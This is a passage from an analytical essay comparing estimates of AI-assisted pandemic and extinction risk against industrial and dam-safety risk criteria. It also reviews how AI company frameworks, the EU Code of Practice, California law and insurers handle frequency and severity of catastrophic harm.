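| FERC | One dam | 1 to 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 750,000 |
| Bureau of Reclamation | One dam and its dikes | Slope ends at 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 750 |

The four limits are within a factor of ten of each other at 10 deaths, but differ by a factor of 100 million at a million deaths. Someone could therefore make the risk look as bad as possible by choosing the Dutch line, or play it down by choosing the Bureau's. The comparisons below use the HSE line because it is between these extremes and has a simple formula.

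Because the criterion line has a slope of −1, the gap at any death toll N is N × F(N) divided by 0.01. The AI scenario has an F(1 million) of 0.0053 a year, which is 530,000 times the limit. Both gaps are the same at 10 million deaths as at 1 million, because the curves and the line all fall tenfold between those points. The gaps are slightly larger in between.

At eight billion deaths, the limit is 1 in 800 billion a year. The illustrative extinction rate of 0.00014 a year is about 110 million times that limit. However, the limit comes from extending a line a long way from a single point, since eight billion is 160 million times the 50 deaths that HSE wrote about.

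### From one site to the whole world

HSE's limit applies to a single industrial activity, while the biological curve covers attacks anywhere in the world. If a country has 1,000 sites that each just meet the limit, their combined line is 10/N, or 1 in 100,000 a year at a million deaths. If 200 countries each have that many sites, the combined line is 2,000/N, or 1 in 500 a year at a million deaths.

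The table shows how far each risk is above these lines. Extinction is measured at eight billion deaths and the others at a million.

| Risk | Frequency per year | One site | 1,000 sites | 200,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological baseline | 0.00075 | 75,000 times | 75 times | 0.4 times (below the line) |
| AI scenario | 0.0053 | 530,000 times | 530 times | 2.6 times |
| AI's uplift alone | 0.0045 | 450,000 times | 450 times | 2.3 times |
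| Natural pandemics | 0.04 | 4 million times | 4,000 times | 20 times |
| Extinction (illustrative) | 0.00014 | 110 million times | 110,000 times | 560 times |

Every risk is still far above the line when the line is adjusted for the number of sites in one country. If it is adjusted for the number of sites in the world, the baseline is below the line and the AI scenario is above it by a factor of only 2.6. That factor is small compared with the uncertainty in the scenario, whose 90% range for the chance of an epidemic covers a factor of 85. The result now depends mainly on the number of sites, which is a guess.

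The larger allowances are also generous at this death toll, because multiplying the line allows for disasters that the industry can't cause. No ordinary chemical works could kill a million people, so 200,000 real sites would add almost nothing to F(1 million), even if many of them only just met the limit at 50 deaths. However, using the one-site line globally would hold the whole world to a limit meant for one company. No regulator has adopted either version as a limit for national or global risk.

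The same problem arises within a single agency. The Bureau of Reclamation applies its line to each facility, not to the combined risk from all of them. It is responsible for 360 dams and dikes whose failure could do serious harm. If each were a separate facility with a 1 in a million chance per year of killing 1,000 people, the chance that at least one did so would be about 1 in 2,800 per year.

### Natural pandemics are further above the line

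The influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 and the COVID-19 pandemic each killed at least a million people. That is four events in a little over a century, or about 0.04 a year, excluding AIDS, whose deaths have been spread over decades. The rate is uncertain with so few events, but even its lower 95% confidence limit, about 0.01 a year, is higher than the AI scenario's 0.0053.

Natural pandemics are therefore further above every version of the line than the AI scenario is, so being above the line doesn't show that AI is uniquely dangerous. People have lived with influenza for centuries, which suggests that the extended line poorly describes what society tolerates at this scale.

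HSE considers such comparisons useful because they put industrial accidents beside natural disasters "with which society has to live". But having to live with one risk is not a reason to accept another. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argues that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year who never agreed to the risk would get little sympathy if it defended itself by saying those deaths were hardly noticeable among the natural ones. The pandemic comparison weakens the case for using the line, but it doesn't show that AI's contribution is acceptable.

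### Judging only what AI adds

HSE's limit assumes that the hazardous activity has an operator and benefits somebody. The operator can make the site safer or close it, and the public can decide whether the benefits are worth the remaining risk. FERC even allows a dam to exceed its line in extraordinary circumstances, such as when the dam brings special benefits to society and cannot feasibly be made safer.

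Baseline epidemics have no operator and no benefits. The baseline alone is 75,000 times higher than the one-site line allows, so the total would be intolerable even if every AI system were switched off. Comparing the total with this line therefore can't guide decisions about AI, because the result is the same whatever AI companies do.

A natural response is to compare only AI's uplift with the line, since companies and governments can change that uplift. Dam regulators do something similar. FERC applies its line to the extra deaths caused by a dam breach and sets no limit for deaths from large releases of water while the dam is working as intended.

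By Righetti's numbers, the uplift is above every version of the line in the table. Dividing the uplift among developers makes little difference under the one-site line. If ten companies each contributed a tenth of it, each company's share would still be 45,000 times the limit.

However, the stricter lines weaken this reply because they would rule out almost any uplift from AI. Under the one-site line, AI could raise the baseline frequency of million-death epidemics by at most about 0.0013%. The limit would be about 1.3% under the 1,000-site line and about 270% under the 200,000-site line.

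No laboratory trial could show that a model met either of the stricter limits. Using the novice trial's pooled estimate in Righetti's model gives about 0.00006 additional epidemics a year that kill at least a million people. This is about 6,000 times the one-site limit and six times the 1,000-site limit, although the pooled estimate was also consistent with no effect. Even if a developer's model had no effect, the developer could not prove this with a trial of that size or one a hundred times larger.

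The benefits of AI are also harder to assess than those of an oil refinery. Ministers who judged the risk at Canvey Island were considering a specific group of installations, with known products and neighbours. Koessler and colleagues list the corresponding choices for AI: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty about both. Extending HSE's line would settle all three by reusing a decision made about industrial sites beside the Thames.

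### When the uncertainty band crosses the line

The biological baseline is above the one-site line even at the low end of its uncertainty range. Its 5th percentile at a million deaths is 0.00009 a year, 9,000 times the limit. The 200,000-site limit of 0.002 a year falls between that figure and the 95th percentile of 0.0063, so a regulator using this limit needs a rule for deciding whether the risk is above the line.

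One rule is to require the mean to be below the line. Another is to require this of the 95th percentile. A third is to set the largest share of the candidate curves that may be above the line, for example 25%. (At a single death toll, a maximum share of 5% would be the same as the 95th percentile rule.)

The next table applies these rules to the biological baseline and to an invented risk that is probably very low. The invented risk's frequency has a 97% chance of being 0.0001 a year and a 3% chance of being 0.1 a year. The limit is 0.002 for both.

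| Rule, at 1 million deaths | Biological baseline | Invented risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean below the line | 0.0017, passes | 0.0031, fails |
| 95th percentile below the line | 0.0063, fails | 0.0001, passes |
| At most 25% of curves above the line | 22%, passes | 3%, passes |

The mean and the 95th percentile give opposite results for each risk. The baseline's mean is just below the limit, but its band is so wide that its 95th percentile is above the limit. For the invented risk, nearly all the expected harm comes from a 3% chance that events killing a million or more people happen about once a decade, and the 95th percentile leaves out that chance.

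The result can also change at other death tolls. With the lognormal tail, the baseline is closest to the line at around 3 million deaths, where its mean is slightly above the limit. About 29% of the curves are above the line there, so the baseline would also fail the 25% rule. An assessor who checked only at a million deaths would miss this.

Dam regulators leave more room for judgement. When a range of estimates is partly above the line, FERC considers whether that part is significant enough to justify action or further study, and uses the whole range to decide how urgent the matter is. It treats a large gap between the mean and the median as a sign that the highest estimates may be raising the mean. When the Bureau of Reclamation modifies a dam, its rule of thumb is that the mean risk afterwards should be no more than a tenth of the limit set by the line. With that margin, the limit for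 the biological baseline would be 0.0002, and its mean of 0.0017 would exceed it.

The Bureau also stopped having its spreadsheet calculate uncertainty bands automatically. Staff had come to see the bands as objective and hesitated to change them even when they didn't match what the team knew. The bands on an AI curve could be treated as objective in the same way, even though most of the curve's inputs are expert judgements.

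For mass-casualty events, the mean is the best single rule because it tracks expected harm. But one expert's extreme estimate can push the mean above the line, so the assessor should also publish the share of curves above the line. The regulator should choose the rule before seeing the estimates, because otherwise anyone who dislikes the result can propose a different rule.

### How small the probability of extinction would have to be

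The industrial lines are least helpful for extinction, but physicists have faced a similar question. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, some people worried that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter on Earth into a different form. Two groups of physicists wrote reassuring assessments. Both gave theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible and cited evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and stars are not being destroyed at any noticeable rate.

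From this evidence, one group calculated that the chance of disaster over the collider's planned ten years was less than 2 in 100 million. It called this bound "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about six billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious assumptions gave a bound of 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. An earlier draft from that group had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew such descriptions after Kent criticised them.

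Kent argues that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, which is the expected death toll when the risk bound of 2 in 100 million is multiplied by the world's population. If society is averse to large disasters, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number of people. The physicist who led a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, disagreed and called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But without some such calculation, it is hard to explain why a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone should be reassuring.

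Kent derived a stricter limit from British rules on radioactive waste. As Kent reads them, a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people is unacceptable. Killing everyone would mean about six billion deaths, roughly a billion times as many, so a consistent limit would be a billion times lower, or 10^−15 a year. Kent thinks the acceptable probability should be well below that.

This counts only people alive today. If the Earth remained habitable for about another billion years and supported ten billion people at a time, each living a hundred years, there would be 10^17 future lives, ten million times the present population. Counting those lives equally with present ones lowers the limit to 10^−22 a year. Kent accepts that this step is controversial.

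Some people involved in collider policy discussed a much looser limit, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent puts at roughly one in a billion a year. Kent raises the same objection to this test as to the pandemic comparison, and adds that people may be able to deflect asteroids.

The table compares these limits with the illustrative extinction rate and with the much lower rate that the 2022 superforecasters' answers imply for the years to 2030.

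| Basis for the limit | Limit per year | Illustrative rate (0.00014) | Superforecasters to 2030 (0.0000001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation's flat line | 10^−6 | 140 times | 0.1 times (below the limit) |
| Asteroid test | 10^−9 | 140,000 times | 100 times |
| HSE's one-site line, extended | 1.25 × 10^−12 | 110 million times | 80,000 times |
| Kent, people alive today | 10^−15 | 140 billion times | 100 million times |

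The superforecasters' rate is below the first limit, which the Bureau chose because of the cost of improving dams, but both forecast rates are well above all the other limits. If one of these stricter limits is accepted, the risk exceeds it whichever forecast is right, whereas the result for epidemics depends on the forecast.

The physicists calculated upper bounds on the collider's risk, like the one from quiet years described earlier, whereas the AI figures are estimates. Kent advises asking whether one would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound. AI has no equivalent of the Moon to provide a bound, because there is no natural record of powerful AI systems running for billions of years. Forecasters who give low estimates therefore can't rule out higher ones.

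Even the asteroid test, which requires the probability of extinction by 2100 to be below about 1 in 14 million, would be impossible to apply with forecasts. As described earlier, changing the format of a question moved the public's estimates by about six orders of magnitude, so a panel's answer could not establish that AI met the test. Aviation can use very small probabilities because it has enough flights to check them against experience, which nobody can do for extinction. Koessler and colleagues cite an American limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year at that limit, there would be one such failure every 20 years on average, and the accident record would eventually show whether the estimate was badly wrong.

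A common objection to Kent's limits is that they ignore benefits. Kent partly agrees, but points out that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. At the illustrative rate, extinction accounts for about 1.1 million expected deaths a year. Around 60 million people die each year, so AI would have to prevent nearly 2% of all deaths to offset this. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases might find that plausible. But the calculation leaves out future generations and any special aversion to losing everyone at once, and not everyone exposed to the risk would have agreed to it.

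Another objection is that such strict limits would stop too many useful activities. Kent replies that this is speculation until someone identifies the activities, and that society could revise a limit that proved unworkable. For the collider, more theoretical work and careful preliminary experiments could probably have lowered the bounds before it ran at full power.

Kent's most practical recommendation is that society should discuss acceptable limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, start the safety research well in advance, and involve experts who have no stake in the outcome. At Brookhaven, people discussed what risk was acceptable after the calculation had been done, and those who called the risk acceptable were mostly physicists and administrators. Compton, for whom the Compton constant is named, may have been the first person known to have set a figure in advance, reportedly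 a limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb test. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up.

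## How AI risk proposals, laws and insurers use frequency and severity

Kent wanted society to discuss acceptable risk before anyone proposed an experiment. For AI, that requires a limit stated as a frequency and a severity, an estimate of the risk, and a rule for what happens when the estimate is above the limit. Existing proposals differ on who should supply each of these and how far to trust the estimate.

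At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the companies could define these thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. They have mostly used capabilities.

### Using a risk limit to choose a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues would keep capability thresholds but derive them from a limit on risk. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to find the capability at which the risk would reach that level, and test its AI models for that capability.

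Suppose a company limits its models to adding 0.002 epidemics a year (an invented figure). In Righetti's biological model, each additional percentage point of science graduates who can make a virus adds about 0.0003 epidemics a year if nothing else changes, so the limit would allow a rise of about six points. If these graduates also become twice as likely to try, as Righetti assumes in the AI scenario, it would allow a rise of less than three points. Righetti's threshold of ten points would be too lax in both cases. If the limit were ten times stricter, the company would have to detect a rise of well under one point, which is too small for any trial like the one with novices to detect.

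The paper gives five arguments for risk thresholds. One is that they make spending on safety more consistent, though the paper concedes that risk estimates alone could achieve this. Thresholds also concern harm to society, which is what the public cares about, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. They link each estimate to a decision, so companies can't just ignore it. They prevent companies from deciding that a risk is acceptable after seeing how large it is. Finally, they let companies choose their safeguards, which gives them a reason to look for cheaper and better ones.

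The main argument against them is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Another is that AI, like electricity, has so many uses that a developer can't foresee or take responsibility for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts face the same problem and don't hold people liable for everything they help to cause. A regulator could likewise specify which harms count. A further objection, discussed at the end of this section, is that companies may produce artificially low estimates.

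The last objection is that people disagree about how much risk is acceptable, as the differences between industrial criterion lines show. The reply is that AI companies already make this judgement implicitly whenever they release a model.

Because the estimates are unreliable, the paper recommends that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. For example, a company that exceeds one could have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is sensible, but it leaves a large loophole. The paper would let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lax by the company's own estimates, if the capability is very beneficial or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. Since all current estimates are unreliable, a company could almost always claim good reason to distrust them. Requiring it to publish that reason, or to get a regulator's agreement,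 would make the exception harder to abuse.

### Bands instead of a curve

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) argues that exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision. In its method, assessors put each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, and a table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

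Most of the likelihood bands cover a factor of ten. The severity bands get wider as the harm increases, with lower bounds of 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. All but the first of these bounds are rounded products of consecutive Fibonacci numbers. For example, 21 × 34 is 714, rounded to 700, and 21 × 34 × 55 is 39,270, rounded to 40,000.

Righetti's epidemics can serve as a test of the method, which lets assessors give one scenario several pairs of bands if it could turn out more or less severe. The table below does this for the epidemics over one year. The first two rows use the lognormal severity distribution, though the Pareto tail gives the same levels for them. The last row uses the Pareto tail.

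| Deaths | Baseline, per year | Risk level | AI scenario, per year | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 3.5 million | 0.0012 | 6 | 0.0084 | 6 |
| 3.5 million to 500 million | 0.00028 | 6 | 0.0019 | 7 |
| 500 million or more | 0.0000015 | 7 | 0.00001 | 7 |

In the first row, AI makes epidemics seven times as frequent, but both frequencies fall within the same band, so the level doesn't change. The method's summary is the highest level found. With the lognormal tail, the last row drops to level 6 or below, and the summary rises from 6 to 7 when AI passes Righetti's thresholds. With the Pareto tail, the summary is 7 whether or not AI passes them, so a regulator who saw only the summary would conclude that AI had made no difference.

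Reporting only the highest level also hides the number of scenarios. Ten separate scenarios at level 6 are together ten times as likely as one, and a tenfold rise in likelihood usually raises the level by one, but the summary is still 6. A frequency-severity curve is meant to show this cumulative effect. The method also produces a grid that counts the scenarios in each combination of likelihood and severity bands. An assessor could add up their frequencies from the deadliest band downwards to get a rough curve, as long as the scenarios don't overlap.

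The bands also equate financial losses with deaths. The 700-death band starts at $7 billion and the 3.5-million-death band at $35 trillion, or $10 million per death in both cases. The 40,000-death band starts at $40 billion, or $1 million per death, which is probably a mistake. As a result, a computer worm that cost $100 billion would be one band higher than it would be at $10 million per death.

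The method's strength is that assessors have to record the causal steps, evidence and main assumptions for every scenario, and how much the result would change if those assumptions were wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues have built this into a spreadsheet, which was still in early testing when they published. A team could use it to find and document scenarios, then replace the bands with numerical estimates for the most important ones.

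### Limits set by regulators

A company could set its own limit under both of these approaches. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which society sets the tolerances in advance, developers model the risk, and regulators compare the results with those tolerances. Developers would express their estimates as a probability and an amount of harm, such as the number of lives affected. Independent experts would audit the risk model, and the regulator would decide whether the AI model could be released. The paper presents this as one option and leaves the level of tolerance to democratic debate.

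Aviation already works similarly. Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not aircraft makers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

A limit set at a single level of loss doesn't account for how far losses could exceed it. Banks often use value-at-risk, which is one point on a curve of possible losses. If a portfolio's one-day value-at-risk is $1 million at 95% confidence, there is a 5% chance of losing more than $1 million in a day. The figure is the same whether the worst days cost $2 million or $200 million. A second measure, the average loss on those worst days, reflects the difference. An AI limit that applied only at 50 deaths would have the same weakness as value-at-risk, so a regulator should set limits at several death tolls or also limit the expected number of deaths.

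Touzet and colleagues don't think probabilities are enough for the gravest harms. They reviewed five fields (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that all combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the failure is. For example, an aircraft must be able to climb safely after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme refuses to certify a submarine on the basis of probabilistic estimates, because nobody can verify them.

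The paper concludes from this that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove it. But the industrial requirements only call for showing that a system can survive a specified accident under stated assumptions, which doesn't make the probability of harm zero. A reactor that passes could still melt down in an accident nobody specified. The paper accepts that nobody can currently provide such proofs for AI, because developers can't list all the ways a general-purpose model might fail. Until they can, a regulator would have to either enforce the rule literally and ban the most capable models, or set a limit on probability.

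Europe's rules combine company estimates with official oversight but do not set a common limit on risk. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and companies can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code requires companies to apply criteria for accepting risk and to add a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. Companies must also explain in a report why they went ahead with a release.

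The Code does not require a numerical probability. A company can express its estimate as a range of percentages and euros, but it can also call the risk "moderate", or describe its probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". Verbal ratings make the safety margin hard to check. If a company sets a limit of 0.002 events a year and estimates 0.0002, a reader can calculate that the margin is a factor of ten, but not if the company sets the limit at "high" and estimates "moderate". Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out the margin, generally judge each risk separately, and rarely say how they would judge the total.

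Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a court could recognise a breach of a promise to keep F(1,000) below 0.0001, but probably not a breach of a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

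### What company frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues scored how well each of the twelve frameworks defined risk tolerance, the most risk the company would accept. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The other nine, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, scored below 10%. Nearly all the companies scored zero for seeking public or expert advice on how much risk to accept.

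Meta did best because its framework named specific outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind's framework referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Its thresholds for misaligned AI had no acceptance criteria because the company considered them exploratory. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, mainly for its safeguards and governance. For misuse, its framework described how hard it should be to get dangerous help from a protected model, but not how much risk could remain.

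Some frameworks included numbers, but not probabilities of harm. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up its own development was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is precise enough to test, but it measures capability. Nvidia defined risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but did not seem to apply the formula to particular scenarios. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

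The scores partly reflect the scorers' views. Stelling and her co-authors did the work at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk management, and they took their criteria from a framework that SaferAI staff had helped to write. SaferAI had also contributed to the framework of G42, an AI company that came third overall. A scorer who doubted that the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated would not mark a company down for leaving it out. But companies could also earn credit for describing unacceptable outcomes in words, and several failed to do even that clearly, so missing probabilities only partly explain the low scores.

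The scores reflect what companies wrote in their frameworks in 2025, not what they did. A company may estimate probabilities internally without publishing them, in which case outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept to its limit.

### What insurers can price

Insurers already use the dollar version of the frequency-severity curve, which they call a loss exceedance curve, to price cover in layers. If a policy pays for losses between $10 billion and $20 billion, the expected annual payout is the area under the curve between those two points.

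The worm survey shows how uncertain such a price would be. If frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in losses, the superforecasters' baseline of 0.05 worms a year gives an expected payout of about $350 million a year for this layer. The experts' estimate of 0.53 a year for the AI scenario gives about $3.7 billion.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. Insurers had taken a position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They claimed to cover 53% of those 461 and excluded 20%, and the rest were unclear. The cover is mostly for ordinary business losses, such as those from a chatbot's false statements or a model that gets less accurate over time. Actual contracts may cover less than insurers advertise.

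Other insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers that use standard forms from the company Verisk have been able to exclude generative AI from their general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion, which by the paper's count applies to 39 of the 55 threats.

Leung and colleagues point out that many of the excluded risks are insurable elsewhere, so these exclusions don't prove that AI risk can't be priced. An insurer may not want AI claims under a policy that it priced for something else. The lack of claims data is better evidence that AI risk is hard to price. None of the AI products has a published loss history, and two of the main providers had been selling cover for less than two years. A companion study of 3,054 AI incidents found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products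 covered gradual loss of accuracy, which had caused none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem.

The paper's hardest case is a failure in one AI model that thousands of companies use. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and rarely more than $130 million. If all the claims come from the same faulty model, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer now needs access to $10 billion. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, annual premiums must total about $600 million, six times the expected payout. No product in the study covers this kind of combined loss across many customers.

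A catastrophe bond is one way to raise the money. Investors buy the bond and earn interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified event happens, such as a hurricane above a certain strength. Leung and colleagues explain that the market has no AI catastrophe bonds because nobody has agreed on which event should trigger the loss. Outages are an unreliable trigger, since a model could go offline for a day with little loss or cause large losses while still running. Mass-casualty events are harder still, because an epidemic that someone started with a chatbot's help might involve no outage, and investigators could take years to establish what the chatbot contributed.

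A law could require developers to insure against catastrophic liability, as many countries require drivers to insure against accidents. In principle, the premium would make a developer pay for the risk it creates, and a safer model would cost less to insure. But for full cover, developers' combined premiums would have to exceed the value of the additional deaths in Righetti's AI scenario, which is between $100 billion and $500 billion a year, depending on the method of calculation. The largest policy limit that the insurability paper lists for an AI liability product is $50 million, which would compensate for fewer than six deaths at Righetti's value of $8.75 million per death.

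Compulsory cover would therefore need a cap, with the government or the victims bearing the losses above it. One model is the United States' terrorism insurance programme, in which the government shares very large losses with insurers. Leung and colleagues consider a public backstop the best source of money for extreme losses but the least likely to appear soon, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. A backstop would also weaken the incentive to be careful, unless developers and insurers had to pay a substantial share of the losses first.

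### When developers estimate their own risk

A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model has an interest in finding the model's risk tolerable. Setting the risk limit in advance makes it harder for the company to raise the limit when the estimate comes out too high. It also lets outsiders see if the company later weakens the limit. Stelling and colleagues say that companies have weakened some other commitments in the frameworks without clear justification. But a fixed limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate instead, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge.

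A small bias in each factor can change the result. Suppose the limit is 0.002 epidemics a year and an unbiased estimate, the product of five factors, would be 0.006. If the company sets each factor 20% too low, the product falls by two-thirds, to just under 0.002, and the model passes. Each of the five choices would look reasonable, and nobody would have to lie, because Righetti's reviewers disagreed by far more than 20% about individual parameters.

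Publishing the assumptions lets readers see that all five lean the same way, replace any figure they distrust and check whether the model still passes. But some of the reasoning may be too dangerous to publish, as in Righetti's report, and a company could use that justification to hide a weak estimate. A regulator with security clearance would have to check the unpublished parts.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to counter the bias by having a team discuss its differences and then report the highest estimate that remains. This works if at least one member is willing to give an unwelcome answer. If the company chooses only optimists, even their highest estimate may be too low. The rule also makes results depend on team size, since the highest of ten estimates will usually be above the highest of three. A regulator comparing two companies would therefore penalise the one that consulted more people.

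Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each part of the estimate to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one could estimate how much AI helps with the idea, another how much it helps with acquiring the material, and so on. An assessor who sees only one part can't easily work out which answer would get the model approved. But the parts depend on one another, as laboratory and operational success do in Righetti's model, so whoever assesses the later steps needs to know who has completed the earlier ones.

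Outside assessors have less to gain from a low estimate, but they may still want the company to hire them again. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company could promise an independent audit and then choose auditors without enough expertise or independence. Internal checks are also weak in the companies' written policies, where seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

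Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, which is part of the appeal of using underwriters in *Dark Speculation*. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. An insurer with a $50 million limit has strong reason to study how often losses reach $50 million, but almost no reason to study whether they could reach $50 billion, so the most severe losses, at the far right of the curve, would get the least attention.

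The most promising remedy is to give each estimate to whoever has the information for it. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. The developer could therefore estimate how much its model helps an attacker, and a public agency could estimate how many people would try, how often they would be caught and how many people an attack would kill. In the example above, if the developer estimated only two of the five factors and set both 20% too low, the result would be 0.0038 and the model would still fail.
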